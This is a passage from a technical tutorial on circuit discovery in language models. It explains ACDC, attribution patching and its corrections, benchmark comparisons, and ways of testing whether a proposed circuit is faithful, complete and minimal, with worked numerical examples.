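If the receiver is a head, path patching can alter its query, key or value alone. Wang and colleagues used this to find that the S-inhibition heads act mainly on the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. In their version of path patching, the MLPs between sender and receiver also responded to the change, so an effect they call direct may have passed through an MLP. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending the method to any number of paths.

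### ACDC's greedy search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC, described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It works backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues did by hand.

1. Start with the whole graph as the candidate circuit, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Go to the output node and take the edges into it one by one, starting with those from the latest layers.
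3. Remove an edge temporarily by giving it its value on the corrupted prompt. All the edges removed so far keep their corrupted values too.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the candidate's. If removing the edge raised it by less than $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Move to the next node towards the input and repeat until every node has had its turn.

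Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the published circuit.

Other results were less reliable. On the indirect object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it did poorly when it replaced removed edges with corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly when it set those edges to zero.

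A greedy search also has trouble with components that can replace each other. In an OR gate, ACDC removes whichever component it tests first and then has to keep the other. SparseGPT's choices similarly depend on order.

Even when ACDC tests edges in a fixed order, small changes in the prompts can change which edges it keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC three times under each of five conditions on five Pythia models, using a task that required copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Repeated runs under the same condition kept different edges, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable. ACDC therefore returns one working set of edges, and the model may still use an edge that ACDC leaves out.

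ACDC doesn't save forward passes either, because the published algorithm tests each edge once, which means 1.6 million tests for Llama-3.1-8B. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe the compute it needs as exponential in the number of nodes, but the number of edges, and so of tests, grows only with the square of the number of nodes.

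### One gradient in place of many patches

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the rest of the prompt fixed. Patching changes the activation by $\delta$. A Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta \;+\; \dots,$$

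where $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient, the rate at which the measure changes as each number in the activation changes, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

For every component, two forward passes, one on each prompt, give $\delta$, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives $\nabla_a M$. These three passes replace the 156 or 458,752 passes needed before.

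The measure must have a nonzero gradient at the starting point. KL divergence from the clean run doesn't, because it is at its minimum there, so every component would get an estimate of zero. Optimal Brain Damage handles a zero gradient by using second derivatives, while Syed and colleagues switch to measures like the logit difference.

### Where the estimate fails

Suppose a single activation $a$ passes through a sigmoid, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and the patch moves it between 0 and 6. The output changes by

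$$\sigma(6) - \sigma(0) = 0.9975 - 0.5 \approx 0.50 .$$

The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$. At 0 the slope is 0.25, so the estimate is $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$, three times too large. At 6 the slope is about 0.0025, and the estimate is 0.015, more than thirty times too small. (From the high end, the true change and the estimate are both negative, but only their sizes matter here.)

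Averaging the slope along the way, a method called *integrated gradients*, fixes this. The slopes at 1, 3 and 5 are 0.197, 0.045 and 0.007. Their mean is 0.083, and $6 \times 0.083 \approx 0.497$, which is almost exactly right. With enough points this always works, because the average slope times the distance is the integral of the slope, which equals the total change. With few points, the result depends on where they are. Slopes at 0, 2 and 4 would have given 0.75.

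The case is realistic because attention weights behave this way. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the softmax that turns query-key matches into attention weights becomes a sigmoid. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, that sigmoid is nearly flat, so attribution patching can give the head's query or key a score near zero even if patching it would halve that attention.

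Gradient-based estimates of a component's effect can also fail when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $1.0 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true effect.

### AtP* and the edge methods

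AtP*, the method that Kramár and colleagues propose, treats these two failures separately. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. This costs less than two extra forward passes for all the queries and keys together. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In the example above, if the whole indirect effect runs through one layer, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 1.0. In a 12-layer model this raises the average to about 0.1. (That it matches the true effect is a coincidence of the numbers, but the component no longer drops to the bottom of the ranking.)

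Across several models, plain attribution patching found the important components with fewer passes than any of the other shortcuts Kramár and colleagues tried, and AtP* did better still. On one pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, most of AtP*'s improvement came from its correction to queries and keys.

*Edge attribution patching*, from Syed and colleagues, applies the estimate to connections. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input:

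$$\hat\Delta_{s \to r} = (\tilde o_s - o_s)^\top\, \nabla_{x_r} M .$$

The same three passes supply all 32,491 estimates for GPT-2 small. The experimenter then sorts the edges by absolute score and chooses how many of the top edges to keep. This takes less computation than ACDC, but the estimates can still be wrong. Syed and colleagues compared the method with ACDC on three published circuits and found that it matched the human-found edges better on two of them. But on a small model where they could patch every edge exactly, the estimates correlated weakly with the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically about twice as large. A rough ranking was evidently enough to pick out most of the right edges, although the circuits used as the standard were incomplete. Using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than using the estimates alone.

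The integrated-gradients form, EAP-IG, addresses the problem of the saturated sigmoid and has two versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends the clean and corrupted embeddings in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations one layer at a time. With five blends on a 32-layer model, the first version takes about 5 runs and the second about 160.

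EAP-IG-inputs only approximates the sigmoid calculation, because blending the embeddings changes every component at once, whereas an exact patch changes one edge and leaves the others clean. Following the exact patch's path requires averaging gradients for each component separately, which brings back most of the computation the approximation saves.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. They never compute the whole matrix $H$. A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$, which is all the formula needs. They also use the term as a warning sign, with a reliability score

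$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

the size of the correction relative to the estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For large changes, they split $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and apply the corrected formula at each one, which in theory cuts the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

The sigmoid shows what each version can do.

| Estimate of a change of 0.50 | Starting from 0 | Starting from 6 |
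|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| With the second-order term | 1.5 | 0.059 |
| With the second-order term, five steps | 0.51 | 0.49 |

A single correction barely helps because it uses only the curvature at the starting point. The reliability score has the same limitation. It is about 3 at the high end, a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable. But it is 0 at the low end, because the sigmoid has no curvature there, even though the estimate is three times too large.

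In real models, most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of each neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. They class AtP* as a fix that uses only local information, so it can repair a saturated attention weight and still leave the rest of the error.

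They tested the corrections on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The methods in the last two columns take about the same amount of compute, 10 backward passes per head.

| Model and task | Gradient only | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps | Integrated gradients per head |
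|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

(The dashes mark runs that Zhang and Wang judged infeasible, at about 25 GPU-days per task.)

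The correction works very well on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and Llama. On Pythia-410M, one step doubles the error because the patch is too large for a single expansion. On factual recall, the correction hardly helps. The two multi-step methods agree almost perfectly on Gemma, but both are wrong by 40%. This is odd because both should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. Either the response curves too sharply for five or ten steps to approximate, or something other than curvature separates the estimates from the exact effects, so adding more steps may not solve the problem.

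The reliability score is useful but coarse. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged were that far off. The score was much more accurate once Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

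In that task, for example, head 4.11 ranks 7th among the 144 heads under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head, though Wang and colleagues had classed it as a previous token head.

### Which methods localize best

Accurate scores for single components need not produce the best circuit, so comparing methods as circuit finders requires testing the circuits themselves. GIM, a modified backward pass introduced in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), is designed to find better circuits, but Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks.

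*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding the components that matter, using four models and four kinds of task. Each method ranks the edges or components, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It then measures each circuit's faithfulness, defined here as the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that the circuit alone reproduces. The CMD score is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across the sizes, so 0 is best. The CPR score is the average faithfulness, which can exceed 1 and is higher for methods that find components that help.

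Here are some of the CMD scores. The last two rows are from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results of a competition on the same benchmark. "IOI" is the indirect object task.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
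| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
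| Stable-sign selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

Ranking edges works much better than ranking whole components. Part of the gap comes from how circuit size is counted. Keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, so circuits made of whole components can't be as sparse.

Exact patching does badly on Qwen, although it makes no approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few prompts because it is slow. It also tests each edge with all the others intact, so it can't predict what happens when thousands of edges are removed at once. In a model they trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching scored 0.28 at separating circuit edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking and 0.81 for EAP-IG-activations.

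EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both summary scores and is the sensible default, but plain edge attribution patching did better with Llama on the multiple-choice and science questions. These were the two hardest settings in the table, where one might have expected integrated gradients to help most.

The competition entries improved on EAP-IG-inputs in places. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of three edge methods and a learned mask, and it raised CPR on GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43, but it was entered only for the two smallest models. Stable-sign selection drops edges whose estimated effect changes sign across resamples of the prompts. It matched or beat EAP-IG-inputs on most of the tasks entered, but failed on Llama's multiple-choice questions, with 0.45 against 0.14. Neither has replaced EAP-IG-inputs as a general method. The published scores don't include AtP* or Zhang and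 Wang's correction, so how those rank on the benchmark is still unknown.

### When to recheck an estimate

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes the usual practice as ranking edges by their estimated scores and then confirming the highest-ranked ones by patching. This catches components whose scores are too high but misses those whose scores are far too low. It is safer to recheck any component that a claim depends on, whether the claim is that the component matters or that it doesn't.

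1. If exact patching is affordable, skip the estimates. For the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, it usually is.
2. Patch every component named in the conclusion exactly, in both directions. Work down the list by size of estimate and go well past the intended cut-off. Head 4.11 would have missed a cut-off at 20.
3. Patch low-scoring components wherever gradients tend to fail. These include the queries and keys of heads whose attention is close to 0 or 1 in the starting run, and components with a reliability score above 0.3.
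4. Compute the gradient in the corrupted run as well as the clean one, which takes one more backward pass. If the two estimates for a component differ greatly, patch it. The sigmoid would fail this check by a factor of 100. The cause may instead be that other components changed between the runs, but then too a single estimate is not enough.
5. Patch a random sample of what remains. If none of 300 components has an effect above the cut-off, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest do. Among Llama-3.1-8B's neurons, 1% is still about 4,600, so the sample limits what the search has missed but can't clear any particular neuron.

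Measuring a random sample exactly can also improve the estimates for unmeasured components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many neurons have the same sign. They patched 256 neurons per layer exactly, some drawn from all parts of the ranking and the rest chosen because they had the largest estimates. They then used the median error of the first group to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. In Gemma-2-9B, this cut the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time on the largest estimates alone. Using the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings, because those neurons don't represent the others.

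The gain is in the accuracy of the whole list. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so patching the neurons with the largest estimated effects is enough for someone who needs only those ten. Carrying corrections over from earlier prompts is riskier. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B, so Zhang and colleagues' shortcut needs checking against exact patches on each new task.

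## Testing whether a proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour

Exact patching can confirm that each top-ranked component matters, but not that those components together produce the behaviour. To test whether they do, researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and compare what remains with the full model. Wang and colleagues set three standards for their indirect object circuit. A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task about as well as the full model, *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and *minimal* if it contains nothing the task doesn't need.

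### Working out a faithfulness score

Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference on a set of prompts, and $F(C)$ the average after ablating everything outside the circuit $C$. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where smaller is better. Other researchers use a normalised score,

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the average after ablating every component. A circuit that matches the model scores 1, and one that does no better than an empty circuit scores 0.

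A hypothetical model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Only three components affect its logit difference, which is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" on both prompts. Head A adds 2.0 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −2.0 on the Colosseum prompt. Head B adds 0.5 and −0.5, respectively. An MLP adds 1.0 on both because "Paris" is the more common word. The total on the Eiffel Tower prompt is 3.5. Someone might propose head A alone as the circuit.

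Mean ablation over the two prompts sets head B to 0 and leaves the MLP at 1.0, so $F(C) = 2.0 + 0 + 1.0 = 3.0$. Ablating head A as well gives $F(\varnothing) = 1.0$. The score is

$$f(C) = \frac{3.0 - 1.0}{3.5 - 1.0} = 0.80 .$$

Zero ablation also removes the MLP's 1.0, so $F(C) = 2.0$, $F(\varnothing) = 0$, and the score drops to $2.0/3.5 = 0.57$. The table also includes resample ablation, which uses activations from the Colosseum prompt.

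| Ablation | $F(C)$ | $F(\varnothing)$ | Normalised score | Plain share, $F(C)/F(M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Zero | 2.0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Resample | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The circuit is head A in every row. Zero ablation removes the constant preference for "Paris", so the circuit has to account for it, and head A doesn't. The other two methods leave that preference in place. Their normalised scores agree only because the contributions add up and both heads reverse sign between the prompts, which won't hold so exactly in a real model.

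In practice, scores can be far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in Gemma. A score of 3.48 means that the circuit favours its answer much more strongly than the full model does. This is no better than a score of 1, because the circuit leaves out components that reduce this tendency in the full model.

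### Completeness and minimality

When either of two sub-circuits is enough to produce the answer, as in an OR gate, a circuit that contains only one of them is faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues' completeness test exposes this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the model. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the *incompleteness score*

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

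should be small. If $C$ is one of the two sub-circuits and $K$ is all of it, nothing is left of the circuit, while the model still works.

For minimality, each component $v$ in the circuit needs some set $K$ of other components for which

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. In other words, removing $v$ must make a difference after removing $K$. Without $K$, the backup name movers would look useless, since they only take over when the name movers are gone. (The formula in the body of Wang and colleagues' paper omits $K$ from the first term, but their results use the version above.)

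### How the indirect object circuit scored

The gap in logit difference between the circuit and GPT-2 small was 0.46. The model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of its performance. This implies a logit difference of 3.10 for the circuit, but Wang and colleagues' table of minimality results gives 2.62 for the full circuit, or 74% of the model's. They may have used a different sample of sentences for that table.

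The circuit's weak point was completeness. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of whole heads, so Wang and colleagues tried only a few. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a greedy search, which built up $K$ one head at a time, found scores as high as 3.09, nearly the full original logit difference. The high-scoring subsets mixed heads from several classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing. The true worst case may be higher, because their pseudocode picks the head that most changes the circuit's own score, not the one that most widens the gap with the model.

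Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Scores ranged from about 1% of the model's logit difference, for backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, to 37%, for duplicate token head 0.1. The test also uses the absolute value of the change, so a head can pass even if removing it raises the circuit's logit difference. For example, removing name mover 9.6 when the other two name movers were already gone raised it from 1.91 to 2.11.

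Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the circuit they proposed. The simpler circuit did worse on the completeness test when $K$ was a random subset or a whole class, but the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the simpler circuit, even though it left out more of what the model uses.

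### How much the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in testing a proposed circuit. The experimenter decides how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to insert, and at which token positions. The other two choices are whether to destroy or restore the clean signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven published studies they compared made the same six choices.

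Miller and colleagues then kept the indirect object circuit fixed and changed the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of a mean | Lower (statistically significant for heads, not for edges) |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Consistently lower |
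| Take the mean over more three-name sentences | Higher as the sample grows |
| Use "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions, the method that best fits the description, and got a median score well over 100%. If Wang and colleagues had seen this result, they would have had less reason to trust the circuit and might have chosen different edges.

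The last row of the table concerns the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 and 0.4. Dividing the averages gives $1.8/2.05 = 88\%$, while averaging the two sentences' percentages, 80% and 400%, gives 240%. On real sentences, a few percentages reached the tens of thousands, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

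The choice between nodes and edges can matter even more for other circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the edges that ACDC selected with keeping every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. The extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a test that keeps them partly measures the effect of connections outside the proposed circuit.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced the activations outside this circuit with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy was 0%, far below its accuracy with mean ablation. The inserted activations carried evidence for a wrong answer, which the circuit's output had to outweigh. This result doesn't refute the original researchers, who only wanted to find where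 recall happens.

The circuit needed to account for a behaviour can depend on the type of ablation. In a tiny transformer built to compute the proportion of x's in a sequence, one edge carries only the position of each token. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it because positions are the same in every prompt. ACDC had seemed to do poorly on such models when it inserted corrupted activations because Conmy and colleagues had compared its output with the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues compared it with the circuit that resample ablation requires, ACDC and two other search methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

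They advise testing edges with edge ablation, testing positions where the circuit specifies them, and choosing the replacement value to suit the behaviour. For the indirect object task, zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that only has to choose the right name.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, respond to the problem by choosing the replacement value that does the least damage. For a component with activation $a$, they use the constant

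$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x_{[a]}),\, y)\big],$$

where $f(x_{[a]})$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with the activation fixed at $a$, and $L$ is the loss relative to the target $y$. On the same prompts, the loss can't be higher than with zero ablation or a single mean, since both of these also insert a constant. Any remaining damage is then due to missing information and not to a badly chosen constant. However, someone has to fit the constant to data, so it needs testing on other prompts, and it still doesn't settle which behaviour the circuit should explain.

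### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can contain the right components even if the researcher is wrong about what each one computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests the description of those computations. The researcher states what each component computes and from which inputs. The algorithm then replaces activations with ones from other model inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this shouldn't matter.

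In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D reports whether either check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, component C and the third number don't matter.

1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which D should report "yes".
2. Draw another input for which D should also report "yes", say (8, 0, 4). It sets what A and B should find, which is "yes" for A and "no" for B.
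3. Compute A with a first number from any input where that number exceeds 3. Take the other two numbers from a random input.
4. Compute B in the same way, with a second number that doesn't exceed 3.
5. Compute C on a random input.
6. Feed all three results into D, finish the run, and compare the output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the average loss over many rounds should equal the original model's.

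Redwood Research tested proposed circuits in a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. It scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the labels. A hypothesis about which heads inform the output, and what two of them compute, scored 88%. Adding a claim about the third head lowered the score to 72%. In a two-layer language model, the simplest account of induction heads recovered 35% of performance. Revising the account so that the heads could match three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with other changes, raised this to 86%.

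One commenter on the post worried that the method is too strict for a real circuit to pass. It makes every replacement at once, using up to 51 different inputs for the full parentheses hypothesis, so small inaccuracies can add up. A vague hypothesis permits fewer replacements and can outscore a detailed one that is mostly right, so a score means little without considering how detailed the hypothesis is.

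In other cases the method is too lenient. If two features always occur together in the data, it can't distinguish which one a component detects. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can also improve the score. The negative name movers in the indirect object task are such components, and their absence may be why the 13-head circuit was so faithful. Random replacement can even help the model by breaking up correlated noise. When a component represents a continuous quantity, the method swaps activations only between inputs with exactly equal values. If no other input has the same value, it replaces the activation with itself and tests nothing.

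The authors themselves later had doubts about the measure. One wrote that they no longer knew what a score such as 50% meant. Buck Shlegeris still thought the measure was the most reasonable one available, but recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with a practical task.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides this comparison and three stricter tests.

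- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points.
- **Independence.** After ablating the circuit, the rest of the model's score on each prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges, which presumably does nothing useful. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. Each real edge should matter more than most of these edges.

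The comparison with random circuits uses 100 circuits built from random paths through the model. The candidate passes if it is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits at the 5% significance level, which requires beating at least 96 of the 100. The random circuits are then made larger until the candidate no longer beats them. A separate test checks whether ablating the candidate does more harm than ablating a random circuit of the same size.

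The tests covered the indirect object circuit, the circuit for predicting years in GPT-2 small, and two circuits from toy transformers, one that continues repeated text (induction) and one that completes Python documentation (docstring).

| Test | Induction | Indirect object | Years | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
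| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Beats random circuits of this share of the model | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Worse to lose than random edges outside the circuit | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Worse to lose than random edges from the whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

(Shi and colleagues' main text says that the docstring circuit is minimal, but their appendix says that less than half of its edges stand out from the random ones.)

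These circuits are far from arbitrary, but they aren't the exact, self-contained units that the strict tests require. The indirect object circuit beat the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 10% or fewer. About 20% of the indirect object circuit's edges could be removed without making it much less faithful, as could about half of the edges in the circuit for years. Wang and colleagues' minimality result still holds for whole heads, since a necessary head can have unnecessary edges.

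The equivalence test ignores how large the differences are. A circuit that is always 0.01 below the model fails, while one that is 3.0 above it on half the prompts and 3.0 below on the rest passes. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data fail to show a difference, so using too few prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

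For the indirect object and years tasks, inserting corrupted activations into the circuit alone did more harm than inserting them into the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to establish its quality.

### Guarantees over a range of inputs and patches

All these tests sample a limited number of prompts and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full model throughout a continuous range. Their guarantee for patches is

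$$\big\| f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x) \big\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\overline C}(\mathcal{Z}),$$

where $f_G$ is the full model, $f_C$ is the circuit, and $\alpha$ is the set of values inserted outside it. $\mathcal{H}_{\overline C}(\mathcal{Z})$ contains every combination of values that those outside components can take on inputs in a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$. A second guarantee fixes $\alpha$ and lets the input vary. To prove either one, they join a copy of the circuit to the full model and use software for verifying neural networks to bound the difference between the two outputs.

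Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. Their toy model combines six components with XOR, and its output always equals the second input, $x_2$. The first component is $x_2$, and the next two are both $x_1$, so they cancel. A circuit of these three is *locally minimal*, because removing any one breaks it. Yet removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a working circuit of one component. A single greedy pass, like ACDC's, guarantees only something weaker than local minimality. To guarantee local minimality, the algorithm has to keep passing over the remaining components, so the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components.

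The experiments used standard vision models from verification research. The circuits kept their guarantees, while tiny changes to the input could make circuits found by sampling unfaithful. The guarantees haven't been shown to scale to language models, so running several imperfect tests is still the practical option for a circuit in GPT-2 small.

### Checks to run, in order

1. **Test on held-out prompts.** Use new examples of the same sentence type, then different sentence types, and compare both scores with the score on the original prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows why the comparison matters. Its indirect object circuits, found with edge attribution patching, scored between −0.47 and −0.12 on "Mary and John … John" sentences, and between −0.02 and 0.20 on "John and Mary … John". The circuit found on the first type did better on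 the second type (0.20) than the circuit found there (0.12). With scores this low even on a circuit's own sentences, a poor result on new ones isn't evidence that it failed to generalise.
2. **Compare with random circuits.** Start with circuits of the same size, then enlarge them. If an algorithm found the circuit, also check whether it can find an equally faithful circuit for a nonsense task.
3. **Remove the circuit.** Ablate it, leave the rest running, and compare the damage with that from removing random sets of edges of the same size. If the rest still does the task, look for backups. Repeat with zero ablation in case corrupted activations are causing the damage.
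4. **Change the ablation value.** Report zero, mean and resample results, and show the spread across individual prompts as well as the average. Ablate the same units that the circuit specifies. If the scores differ, work out which information each ablation preserves before deciding which one fits the claim.
5. **Predict new behaviour.** Several circuits may pass the first four checks, so use the proposed mechanism to predict something that the search didn't use. Wang and colleagues' circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name too should confuse the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The S-inhibition heads also attended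 to the second "Mary", which the proposed circuit doesn't explain.

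## Finding circuits by learning which parts to remove

Researchers can also use the test of a circuit to find one, by training a mask with gradient descent so that the parts it keeps do well on the task. This replaces scoring components one at a time and then testing the best of them together. Like SparseGPT, this is a form of pruning, but its goal is much narrower. SparseGPT is designed to preserve the output of every weight matrix on general text, while a learned mask has to preserve only the final answer on one task. The activations inside the model can change in any way that leaves the answer right. This makes very small circuits possible, but some of them work differently from the model they came from.

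### The loss and its gradient

Training a mask leaves the model's weights fixed. Each node $i$, which might be a head or a neuron, gets a mask value $m_i$ and passes on

$$h_i = m_i\,a_i + (1-m_i)\,r_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation it computes and $r_i$ is a replacement, such as its mean. The training loss adds the error on the task to the size of the circuit:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i .$$

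In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) start their search for a good $\lambda$ at 0.0001. At that setting, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001.

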